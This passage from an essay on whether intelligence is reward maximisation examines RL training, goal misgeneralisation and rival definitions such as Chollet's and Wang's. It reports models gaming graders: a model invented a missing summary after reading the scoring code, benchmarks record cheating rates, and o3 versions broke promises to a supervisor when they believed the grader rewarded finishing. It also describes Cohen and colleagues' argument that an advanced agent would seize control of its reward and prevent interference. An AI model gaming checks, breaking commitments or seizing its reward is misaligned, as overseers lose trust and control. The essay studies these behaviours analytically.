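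*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the inside of models and found that RL changed the probabilities of the final output but not how models internally represent arithmetic errors. This supports Yue and colleagues, though only for one narrow skill.

On this evidence, RL mainly makes models more reliable and sometimes helps them find solutions they would almost never have found otherwise. It can also make other solutions harder to find. In all these experiments, the model needed pretraining first. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves, but a language model that starts from random tokens will practically never earn a reward. Shen and colleagues found that models with more pretraining also improved faster under RL, both in chess and in a smaller test on mathematics. Pretraining may also limit RL. Yue and colleagues suggest that a model mostly explores the kinds of answers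 it already tends to give, because most other answers are nonsense and earn no reward.

Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, did better in the same comparison. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, so it gained new abilities from imitation without being rewarded itself. But the stronger model had been trained partly with RL, so the result is not clear evidence for learning without reward.

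Most of these experiments used small models, and the most capable systems have since gone much further. Suppose one of them proved a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This wouldn't show that reward made the difference, although a strict reading of the nut-harvester argument would imply that offline learning alone couldn't have produced a proof that no data set contained. To find out, researchers would have to give the model's base version the same problem and a comparable number of attempts, which outsiders can't do if the developer hasn't released that version.

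### How much training now uses reward?

RL has become a large part of training, although few developers publish figures. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that RL took about 1.4 million hours of processor time in one developer's full process, or 17% of the total. These figures leave out some of the work of generating data. The coding company Cursor says in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it used more computation on training after pretraining than had gone into pretraining the base model. For a later version, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's own additional training, including RL, at 85% of the total.

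Cursor's figures aren't typical, because it specialises in programming and builds on models that others have pretrained. Some evidence suggests that larger developers moved in the same direction. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, so its gains over 18 months came from later training. This is an analyst firm's account, not OpenAI's. Epoch AI warns in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that there is little public data on how RL improves with more computation.

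The share of computation is also a poor measure of how much a model learns from reward. When a model pretrains on a 5,000-token text, it gets 5,000 corrections, one for each token. When it writes a 5,000-token solution during RL, it may get only a single mark of right or wrong after finishing the whole solution. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the industry's shift from scaling up pretraining to using large amounts of RL. A developer may therefore use a lot of computation on RL because it is slow, as well as because it is useful.

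Shen and colleagues estimated how developers should divide a fixed budget between pretraining and RL in their chess experiments. The best share for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. With a small budget, extra pretraining helped more, because RL could do little to improve a weak model. These estimates were based on success on the first attempt, and more pretraining was often the better use of the budget when the goal was success within 16 attempts.

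In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) argues that long chains of reasoning, which models learn to write through RL, have probably accelerated the growth of general AI capabilities. They let a model use extra computing time on a hard problem, which a model that answers at once can't do. If so, RL matters more than LeCun suggested when he called it the cherry on the cake, though it still depends on learning without reward.

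### The era of experience

In 2025 Silver and Sutton responded to the success of language models with an essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They acknowledged that learning from human data had produced remarkably general systems, but argued that this method was approaching its limits, because developers had already used much of the best data and because human data doesn't contain discoveries people have yet to make. They expected the next generation of agents to learn mostly from their own experience.

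Unlike current language models, which handle short, separate conversations, these agents would keep learning over months or years. They would act in the world, for instance by running experiments, and use the results to plan. Their rewards would come from measured outcomes rather than a person's opinion of an answer. For example, an agent helping someone get fitter could have a reward that combined heart rate, sleep and steps walked, and the user's feedback would adjust the combination if it led to bad advice.

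This keeps the central idea of *Reward is enough* but changes its emphasis. The pebble collector had one fixed reward, and Silver and colleagues argued that almost any reward would produce intelligence. The fitness agent's reward depends on what its user wants and can change over time, so choosing it well matters a great deal, even if many other rewards would make the agent equally intelligent.

Yue and colleagues cite the essay as a possible way past the limits they found. In their experiments, a model submitted one answer and received a mark, but could not act, see what happened and try something else. If that setup explains the limits, their results are evidence against one way of using RL, not against learning from reward in general. But learning from experience alone is not yet practical for language models, as Shen and colleagues point out, so the question is how good the pretrained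 model has to be to start with.

Sutton has been less willing to accept that starting point. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models learn to mimic people, who have goals, without having goals of their own. In his view, predicting the next word doesn't count as a goal, because it doesn't change anything in the world. He also argued that the models learn what a person would say about a situation, not what would happen in it, so unexpected outcomes don't correct them.

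Patel replied that imitation and RL complement each other, because a pretrained model can earn rewards that a system starting from nothing would never reach. Evidence from R1-Zero and chess supports him. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, added that animals don't start from nothing either, since evolution equips them with a great deal before birth, and he called pretraining "our crappy evolution". Silver and colleagues had made a similar point about the newborn gazelle.

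Sutton's objection about goals is stronger for a model that has only been pretrained than for one like R1-Zero. By his own test, a system has a goal if treating it as having one helps us understand its behaviour. Treating R1-Zero as trying to get the right answer explains why it rechecks its work. Whether a system trained on reward also pursues the reward itself is a separate question.

Sutton's complaint that language models stop learning is harder to answer. Developers usually fix a model's parameters after training, so what it picks up in a conversation doesn't change them. Sutton regards this as a strange idea of learning. "I'm not weird. The field is weird," he says in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He argues that nobody would have needed the phrase "continual learning" before the recent excitement about AI, because all learning was continual. By the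 time of the interview, he had co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning.

According to the published summary of the interview, Sutton thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. This is only an impression, and he now has a commercial interest in the other three quarters. But it is more generous than his remarks about mimicry might suggest. It also shows that he doesn't equate intelligence with reward alone. In the interview, he lists learning, perception and thinking at higher levels alongside having a goal.

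### A wider idea of intelligence or a renewed attachment to reward?

Sutton thinks that researchers' recent success with text has made them forget goals and learning from experience, which RL had always emphasised. If he is right that the field's idea of intelligence has narrowed, language models are a more likely cause than RL.

Pretraining at least gave researchers a reason to widen their ideas of intelligence. Before it, someone who doubted that intelligence requires reward could point only to theories or to programs with narrow skills. Pretrained models showed that a system could acquire a wide range of abilities by learning to predict. They also prompted debate about what else intelligence might require. Most respondents to the survey by Højer and colleagues thought that language models still fell short of intelligence.

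The return of RL has renewed researchers' attachment to reward as a method. DeepSeek's result was "quite influential" among AI researchers, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). The data supplier Scale AI told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that most of its work now involved RL. Scale AI sells data for RL, so it isn't neutral, but its business depends on knowing what developers want to buy.

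There is much less sign of a return to defining intelligence by reward. DeepSeek and Cursor began with pretrained models, whereas developers who believed that intelligence is reward maximisation, best achieved by trial and error, might be expected to train agents from scratch, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. In a November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) listed RL with verifiable rewards as one of three ways to make pretrained models more useful, along with imitating good examples and learning from human preferences. An engineer can use all three without believing that any of them defines intelligence.

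The method could still narrow research in practice, because it works best where a computer can check the answer, as with proofs, programs and exam questions. A computer can't check in the same way whether a letter to a bereaved friend is sensitive. R1-Zero became excellent at mathematics but remained poor at general conversation. DeepSeek had to use other data and rewards to correct this, which a developer less interested in conversation might not have done.

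## Does a system trained on reward pursue reward?

R1-Zero behaves as if it is trying to get the right answer. But in training it was rewarded whenever a checking program accepted its answer, and a model trying to get the reward would recheck its work just as carefully. The two kinds of model would behave differently only if the checker contained a mistake, in which case a model trying to get the right answer would give it and lose the reward, instead of giving whatever the checker accepts.

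Reward always shapes a system trained with RL, but whether the system then seeks reward depends on what it has learned. The word "reward" makes it easy to assume that the system wants it, since people usually want rewards.

### What reward does to a policy

Suppose a robot in a corridor can go left or right. Its policy has two settings, a general tendency to go right (a) and a tendency to go towards a coin (b).

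score = a + b × c

probability of going right = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here c is what the robot sees of the coin, 0.2 if the coin is on the right and −0.2 if it is on the left. These values are small because the coin is hard to see. Both settings start at 0, so the robot goes right half the time.

During training, the coin is always on the right, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching it. After each trip to the right, a simple policy-gradient method, a relative of the one that trained R1-Zero, adjusts the settings:

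change in a = reward × (1 − probability of going right)

change in b = reward × (1 − probability of going right) × c

The first trip raises a to 0.5 and b to 0.1, and the robot now goes right 63% of the time. A trip to the left earns no reward, so a and b stay the same. After many trips, a might be 5 and b might be 1, and the robot almost always goes right. If we move the coin to the left, the score is 5 − 0.2 = 4.8, and the robot still goes right, away from the coin, 99% of the time.

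The reward strengthened both tendencies, but mostly the one with the stronger cue. The reward appears in the rule for changing the settings but not in the policy. If we switched off the reward after training, the robot would behave exactly as before.

### The coin at the end of the level

Real agents have made the same mistake in CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained deep RL agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, and the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

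The agents still got many coins by bumping into them. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. Even that small advantage may have come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The designers had rewarded exactly what they wanted, but reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level had always gone together in training, so pursuing either one earned the same reward.

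The agents did not even pursue their own estimates of future reward. The training algorithm has an actor, which chooses what to do, and a critic, which estimates the return. The reward was for collecting coins, but the critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept running right, past the point where the critic's estimate was highest, all 114 times it reached the wall.

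Langosco and colleagues tested whether such an agent has a goal at all. They used an idea similar to Sutton's test for goals to calculate the probability that a path on a grid came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 99.99% for a path that led straight to where the goal used to be and 7% for a path that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point.

More varied training largely solves the problem in CoinRun. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels helped a lot. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins placed randomly in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. But these agents may still have been pursuing coins rather than the reward for coins. To find out, researchers would have to test them with coins that give no reward, or with reward that doesn't come from coins.

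### Turner's argument and its critics

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that trained agents do not generally try to get reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations the robot was running beforehand, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards the bin. None of those computations involved the button, so the reward doesn't strengthen any that do. If the robot later learns how the button works, it may have a reason not to press it, because doing so would train it to pursue button presses instead of putting rubbish in the bin.

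Turner argues that selecting the agents that get the most reward does not necessarily select those that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for an interest in anything that always accompanies the reward, such as clean floors. Evolution similarly selected for fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness.

Turner's argument was about methods that adjust a policy directly, as in the corridor. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. The clearest examples are agents that plan, such as AIXI, which is designed to pursue reward. An agent that plans with a learned model comes close, but it maximises its own prediction of reward, which may be as wrong as the CoinRun critic's.

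The rubbish robot starts with no information about its button, but a language model has already been trained on text about rewards, tests and graders when its RL begins. If it sometimes reasons about what the grader will reward and scores better as a result, training will strengthen that reasoning too. Turner has since accepted this point. Knowing how reward changes a policy is therefore not enough to predict what a language model will end up seeking.

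### Would a capable agent take control of its reward?

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would interfere with the process that supplies its reward. This is often called reward tampering or wireheading. In a podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* (Hear This Idea), Cohen explains the argument with an imaginary box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

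The agent can explain its past rewards as either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The two have always matched, but the agent could test which one determines its reward by holding a card with a different number in front of the camera. It would find that the reward matches the card. The best way to maximise reward would then be to control what the camera sees and prevent anyone from ever interfering. In an article republished by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

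In the interview, Cohen sets out five assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out strongly biased towards the explanation that its designers intended.
4. It can test the explanations cheaply.
5. It is able to gain lasting control over its reward.

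The second and fourth assumptions depend on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, controlling the camera would raise the reward to 1, and running a test loses the agent one point. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the camera explanation is correct and has 10,000 steps left, it can expect to gain 0.01 × 0.4 × 10,000 = 40 points from testing. With five steps left, it can expect to gain only 0.02 points, which is less than the point it would lose. Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sighted agents as one of the remedies.

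Cohen thinks the third assumption fails for a chess program. "Winning is rewarded" is a far simpler explanation of the program's reward than any that includes a planet, a computer and the people watching it, so the program would never test the alternative. AlphaZero's good behaviour is therefore little evidence of how agents that have to understand the wider world would behave.

The argument also assumes that the agent chooses its actions to maximise whatever it concludes its reward to be. This is true by definition of the idealised agent in the paper, but not of the robot in the corridor. Cohen's best reply is that fixed habits aren't enough for difficult work. For example, an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another has to work out what earns a reward in each. That is plausible, but knowing what earns a reward is different from wanting the reward. A doctor, for example,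 may know which treatments are most profitable for the clinic and still prescribe a less profitable one.

In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study when an RL agent has a reason to tamper with its reward, rather than assuming it always does.

### Reward hacking in language models

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. Almost the reverse happened in CoinRun, where the agents scored badly even though the reward was sound. Reward hacking does not have to involve interfering with the reward process. For example, a model can hack its reward by writing the expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem, without changing the tests.

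*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models on eight kinds of exploitable task. In one, a model had to summarise several articles, but one article's file was empty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the scoring code, saw that it checked only the format, and invented the missing summary. Every frontier model in the study exploited at least some tasks in most of the settings.

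They also compared four pairs of models before and after RL training for reasoning. The rate of exploitation rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. On average it quadrupled in the coding tasks but rose by only 43% in the others. Part of the increase reflects greater ability, because some of the models could not get far enough in a task to cheat before the training.

RL doesn't always lead to frequent cheating. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), R1-Zero had the highest cheating rate, 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares R1-Zero with a related model, DeepSeek-V3, whose rate was 0.6%. The paper treats the difference as suggestive evidence about one family of models, not as a general law.

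Newer models still cheat, at rates that vary greatly with the test. *OWE-Bench* (2026) found attempts to cheat in 38 of 2,912 long engineering trials, or 1.3%. The highest rate for any of its 14 models was 5.3%, and no attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), at least one of eight models tried to cheat on 18 of 20 programming tasks, and more models tended to try on harder tasks.

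In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 15.9% of its runs and GLM-5.2 in 25.0%, but telling the models not to cheat reduced these rates to zero or nearly zero. This suggests that much of the cheating came from a loose understanding of what was allowed, rather than from pursuing a high score by any means. However, a model that pursued only a high score might also obey if it predicted that the grader would penalise disobedience.

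### Do the models aim at the score?

A model may cheat out of a narrow habit, such as skipping any test that fails, without considering the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks for a broader tendency, calling a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during RL, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The models then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although they needed it to finish the task. The table shows how often they broke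 the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues used trivial preferences, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. As RL training continued, the models increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices among the other three changed much less.

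Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. After gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat on coding tests, its average shift towards the grader's preference in one test of coding style rose from 33 to 86 points. The invented documents never mentioned the tricks it had learned, so it seems to have picked up a more general tendency to please graders. The effect was much weaker in Kimi K2.5, where the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

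Some evidence also comes from inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Unlike the robot in the corridor, this model represents something close to reward and uses that representation.

These results are the strongest evidence that RL can produce a system that aims at its score. But the evidence of growth during training comes from one run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the released o3 had further training. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that explicit reasoning about reward increased during the same run, while successful reward hacking stayed very low. In ordinary use, reasoning about grading or oversight appeared in well under 0.1% of the samples OpenAI checked.

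A critic quoted in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* objects that any capable language model will consider where its input came from. This is a fair objection to counting every mention of a grader as evidence of reward-seeking, but it doesn't explain why changing a model's beliefs about the grader changes whether the model keeps a promise.

It is harder to tell why a model tries to please the grader. It might value approval for its own sake, or it might want to keep training from changing its other goals. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* argues that current evidence can't distinguish these motives, partly because both kinds of model would think about reward equally often. Either motive falls well short of what Cohen and colleagues predict, which is that a system would interfere with the process that provides its reward.

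### Trained by reward or maximising it

Training on reward can make a system intelligent without making it a reward maximiser. The CoinRun agents learned to run, jump and avoid enemies because doing so led to reward. In new levels where the coin was in a different place, they kept these skills but collected less reward. They would score as less intelligent there on a measure based only on total reward, although they were just as good at reaching the end of the level.

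The opposite error is also possible. An agent that took control of the camera would earn a perfect return while the world got worse. It would have to be very capable to do this, but its score would no longer measure how good it was at its assigned job.

The same confusion affects *Reward is enough*. Suppose an agent learned perception, language and planning through RL and then used them to pursue something other than reward. This agent would be strong evidence that training on reward can produce intelligence, but it would count against the paper's broader claim that all of an agent's abilities serve to maximise reward, because after training its abilities would serve another goal.

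The distinction also affects forecasts of risk. Someone who assumes that every RL agent maximises reward will expect tampering, and may conclude that the main task is to find a reward, or a set of rewards, that is safe to maximise. If agents pursue whatever accompanied reward in training, even a perfect reward isn't enough, and developers also have to vary the training and check what the agent has learned to pursue. It would be equally rash to conclude from Turner's argument that no trained system will seek reward. The early and late versions of o3 came from the same training run, but only the late one was strongly swayed by what it believed the grader would favour, so a check early in training could have missed the problem.

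## Which broader conceptions of intelligence are there, and can each be restated as reward maximisation?

If training on reward can produce a capable system that doesn't pursue reward, then the system's total reward may not reflect its intelligence. Critics of the reward view have instead associated intelligence with how efficiently a system learns, how well it adapts or predicts, how closely its abilities match a person's, and how far it keeps producing new things. Each conception differs from reward maximisation in some cases. A defender of the reward view can usually specify a reward that the system favoured by a rival conception would maximise, but this reply achieves much more against some conceptions than others.

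### Learning efficiency

Suppose two programs play a new game equally well, but one needed 10 practice games and the other needed 10 million. They will earn the same reward from now on, so a measure based only on their current policies would rate them equally. François Chollet, who devised a series of puzzle tests called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), would call the faster learner far more intelligent.

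Chollet proposed in 2019 that a system's intelligence is how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks. The measure takes account of the system's priors (what it had built in), its experience, and how far each task differs from what it has already met. Leaving out some details, each task contributes:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Suppose both programs start with priors of 50 and reach a skill of 1 on a task of difficulty 100, and each practice game adds 1 to experience. The quick learner scores 100/60, or about 1.7, and the slow one scores about 0.00001. A program with the winning strategy built in would score almost nothing, because the game would not be difficult for it.

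Chollet defines these amounts by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, which no computer can calculate in general. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence cannot be computed either, for the same reason. ARC is the practical substitute for Chollet's measure, and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes ARC's three versions.

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A single rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge, such as the fact that objects persist and can be symmetrical. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles have the same format but need several steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds on each, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1.

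ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has a few keys and a pointer, but no instructions, and nobody says what counts as winning. The score for each level compares the number of actions the system took with the number a fairly efficient person took:

level score = (person's actions / system's actions)²

If the person needed 20 actions and the system 40, the system scores 25%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the person. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking is not counted.

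The best models scored 0.5% or less when the test came out. By September, GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures from December for three newer models. In the right-hand column, the models could keep their earlier reasoning between moves, using software suited to each developer's system.

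| Model | Standard set-up | Keeping earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no figure given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The older puzzles have fallen too. The winning entry in the 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier.

The gaps between the columns suggest that these scores measure a model together with its memory. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game once it could retain its reasoning and condense long histories. No leading model on the official leaderboard at the time had got past the first level of that game. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would probably do badly too, so the right-hand column may be the fairer comparison with people.

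A more serious difficulty is that the score counts experience only from the first move of the game. Chollet's formula also counts priors against a system, and a language model has had an enormous amount of training before the game begins. The foundation suspects that developers' models had in effect practised for the first two tests. For example, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred in its reasoning to the colours that ARC's code numbers stand for, although the prompt had neither named ARC nor explained the code. The foundation therefore keeps most of ARC-AGI-3's games private and made them unlike the public ones. This makes memorising the answers much harder, but a model may still master a game quickly because it has practised extensively on other games, and the score doesn't measure that practice.

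Training on reward can supply some of that practice. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system built on an open language model that plays the unfamiliar games without further training on them. It tests each guess about the rules with a short run of moves, then records in a file which rules it has confirmed or ruled out. Its best entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. For each competition, one of the selected entries also used RL on records of the system's earlier work. Frieder credits the results to many design and training choices together, so it is unclear how much the RL contributed.

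A defender of the reward view can capture much of Chollet's idea by counting reward from the first game. Suppose a win is worth 1 point, and each program loses every game until it has finished learning, then wins every game. Over a lifetime of 1,000 games, the quick learner earns 990 points and the slow learner earns none. Over a billion games, the quick learner's lead shrinks to about 1%. So return is a reasonable measure of learning efficiency when the lifetime is short or the discount factor is low.

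But the program with the built-in strategy would earn all 1,000 points, beating the quick learner, whereas Chollet's formula ranks it last. The defender can fix this by drawing each game at random from a collection too vast for any designer to prepare for. Total reward over short lifetimes in unfamiliar games would then favour roughly the systems that Chollet favours. This does restate his conception as reward maximisation, and ARC-AGI-3 does something close to it, since it also gives a single score. However, the result depends almost entirely on the choice of lifetime and games, which comes from Chollet's conception.

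Chen has two objections that apply to either version. Children learn many things faster than adults, so the definition seems to imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. And if one student learns the first 90% of a subject faster while another learns the last 10% faster, it's unclear which is more efficient. The objection about children is weaker than it looks, because adults learn faster when a new subject builds on what they know, but the formula counts that knowledge against them. Chen also says that the definition assumes unlimited data and computing power. In fact it assumes the opposite, because efficiency matters only when they are limited.

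*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, takes a more moderate position. One speaker doubts that learning efficiency is all we mean by intelligence, but accepts that learning efficiently is a manifestation of it. Defining intelligence as learning efficiency leaves out, for example, an experienced surgeon who has stopped learning.

### Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

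Pei Wang's definition of intelligence, which is older than Chollet's, treats scarcity as a condition of intelligence instead of a quantity to subtract. For Wang, an intelligent system processes information and adapts to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Its memory and processing power are limited, it has to respond in time, and it may face problems that its designer never anticipated.

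Wang points out that most people don't call an ordinary sorting program intelligent. If we reward the program for putting lists in order, it earns the maximum every time, but it already has all the knowledge it needs and never adapts. The two conceptions also classify AIXI differently. AIXI is the ideal agent that gets the highest possible score for universal intelligence, but it has unlimited computing power, so it doesn't meet Wang's condition. In Wang's terms, this perfect reward maximiser isn't a limiting case of intelligence, because it never has to work with limited resources.

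The definition doesn't include a score, but Chen suggests observing how far a system's abilities extend. For example, if a person and a program both learn to recognise faces in Japan, we can test them on faces in Kenya and the Netherlands. David Gamez has proposed adding up a system's results over every environment it might be in. Chen replies that nobody could list all the environments, so the total would depend on which ones the tester included. Legg and Hutter tried to solve the same problem by weighting the environments, but their weights depend on the choice of reference machine.

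Chen's main complaint is that adaptation covers too much. A virus can infect several species, a tardigrade survives freezing, and birds migrate partly by instinct. Most of these examples concern how a species has evolved. A tardigrade survives the cold because of its body chemistry rather than anything it has learned, so Wang can exclude it by requiring the individual system to adapt through its own experience. Bacteria are harder to exclude, because a single bacterium adjusts its movements to the chemicals it has recently encountered. Wang treats intelligence as a matter of degree, and could reply that bacteria have a very small amount of it.

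Adaptation, in Wang's definition, also describes what a system tries to do with what it has, and doesn't guarantee success. Suppose a doctor reasons carefully from the only textbook available, but the textbook is wrong and the patient gets worse. The doctor may have adapted as well as anyone could. A measure based on that patient's recovery would give the doctor a low score, but Wang's definition doesn't require one.

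Crosby and Shevlin suggest in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* that task success should count for slightly more in Wang's definition, and there is a good case for this. If a chess player revised their ideas sensibly after every defeat but still lost to beginners after 20 years, we would admire the effort but wouldn't call the player a brilliant chess mind. Giving success more weight moves Wang's definition towards reward, but the two still differ because the player has to succeed by adapting.

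A defender of reward can account for the remaining requirements by running the agent on a machine with limited memory, penalising it for the time it takes, repeatedly changing its tasks, and measuring its average return. Luck like the doctor's should even out over enough tasks, and an agent that can't adapt will do badly. The sorting program would fail at any task other than sorting. AIXI would be ruled out because it couldn't run on the machine.

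This restatement loses little that matters in practice, but in principle it can fail to distinguish an adaptive system from a fixed table of answers. If the tasks repeated, the table could earn as much reward as the system. A defender of the restatement would then have to call the two equally intelligent or change the tasks, whereas Wang could tell which was intelligent by examining how each worked.

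### Prediction and active inference

Predictive processing is the theory that the brain's main function is to predict what it will perceive and correct itself when it is wrong. Some of the theory's supporters define intelligence as the ability to predict. This ability is easier to measure than adaptation, because neuroscientists can look for error signals in the brain after an unexpected sound, and developers can calculate how wrong a language model's predictions are.

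Chen gives a simple case in which equally good predictions lead to different rewards. Two people predict rain equally well, but only one takes an umbrella, and the other gets wet. If intelligence is prediction, they are equally intelligent. A weather-forecasting system would also count as highly intelligent, even though it never acts on its forecasts. Silver and colleagues make the same objection, that prediction alone doesn't tell an agent how to act.

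The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle offers an answer. It says that living things keep down their surprise, which is a technical term for how improbable an observation is:

surprise = −log(probability of the observation)

Free energy is never less than the surprise and is easier for a brain to track. An organism can reduce it by improving its predictions or by acting to make them come true. Some of these predictions work as preferences. For example, a person's body in effect predicts a temperature of about 37°C, and the person puts on a coat to keep the prediction accurate. Researchers call this way of choosing actions active inference.

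Critics reply with the dark room problem. If animals avoid surprise, they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing unexpected will happen. The usual answer is that an animal also expects to eat. Suppose its built-in expectations give being fed a probability of 0.9 and being hungry 0.1. With natural logarithms, being fed has a surprise of 0.11 and being hungry 2.30. An animal that stays in the room will certainly go hungry, so its surprise is 2.30. If going out gives it a 70% chance of food, its average surprise falls to 0.76, so it should go out.

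That answer makes the theory easy to restate in terms of reward. If the animal's reward is the logarithm of the built-in probability, it gets −0.11 for being fed and −2.30 for being hungry, and the least surprising choice is also the most rewarding. Silver and colleagues' objection no longer applies, but only because the built-in expectations now function as a reward.

In a common version of active inference, however, the two don't quite match. The agent tries to make the probabilities of its outcomes, q, resemble the probabilities it prefers, p. Ignoring a further term that favours informative observations, it minimises:

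risk = Σ q × log(q / p)

Suppose the animal can arrange to eat every day or on nine days out of ten, chosen at random. Eating every day has a risk of 0.11. Eating on nine days out of ten matches its preferences exactly and has a risk of 0, so the animal will choose that. A reward maximiser that likes food would eat every day. No reward that depends only on whether the animal eats can reproduce this choice, because the animal strictly prefers the mixture to both always eating and never eating. The animal therefore violates the independence axiom, as does a bird that keeps its average risk within a limit. A defender of reward maximisation could add a bonus for varied outcomes, but it would depend on probabilities and not on anything that happens to the animal, so it wouldn't be an ordinary reward.

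The disagreement is exact but rather artificial. If the built-in probability of being fed is 0.999, the animal will go without food only one day in a thousand and will behave almost the same as a reward maximiser.

Chen proposes a different revision, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, under which an intelligent system must both predict well and benefit from its predictions. The person with the umbrella is now the more intelligent of the two, and the forecasting system no longer qualifies as intelligent. Chen also distinguishes spontaneous prediction, such as planning a route across a city, from reactive prediction, such as seeing that a rolling pen is about to fall off a table.

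This conception differs from reward maximisation because it requires the benefit to come from the prediction. Someone who wins the lottery with random numbers has benefited without predicting anything, and so has shown no intelligence. An agent that does very well by following a fixed table of actions is in much the same position. We can't make this distinction from reward alone in a single case, but we can if we test the agent often enough in unfamiliar environments.

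The weak point of Chen's hypothesis is its notion of benefit, which Chen accepts depends partly on the observer. An animal that licks its wound would count as intelligent to someone who believes that licking helps the wound heal, but not to someone who believes it causes infection. Yet whether licking helps is a matter of fact, and the observer's opinion shouldn't change how intelligent the animal is. Chen could avoid this problem by measuring the benefit against the animal's own goals, but the hypothesis would then need a theory of those goals, as the reward view does.

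Chen also thinks that AI systems predict mostly by reaction and lack spontaneous prediction. The ARC results are evidence against this. GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in a shorthand it invented and used these notes to keep track of the game and plan its moves. Planning a move involves working out its consequences before making it, which is a clear case of what Chen calls spontaneous prediction.

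### A profile of human abilities

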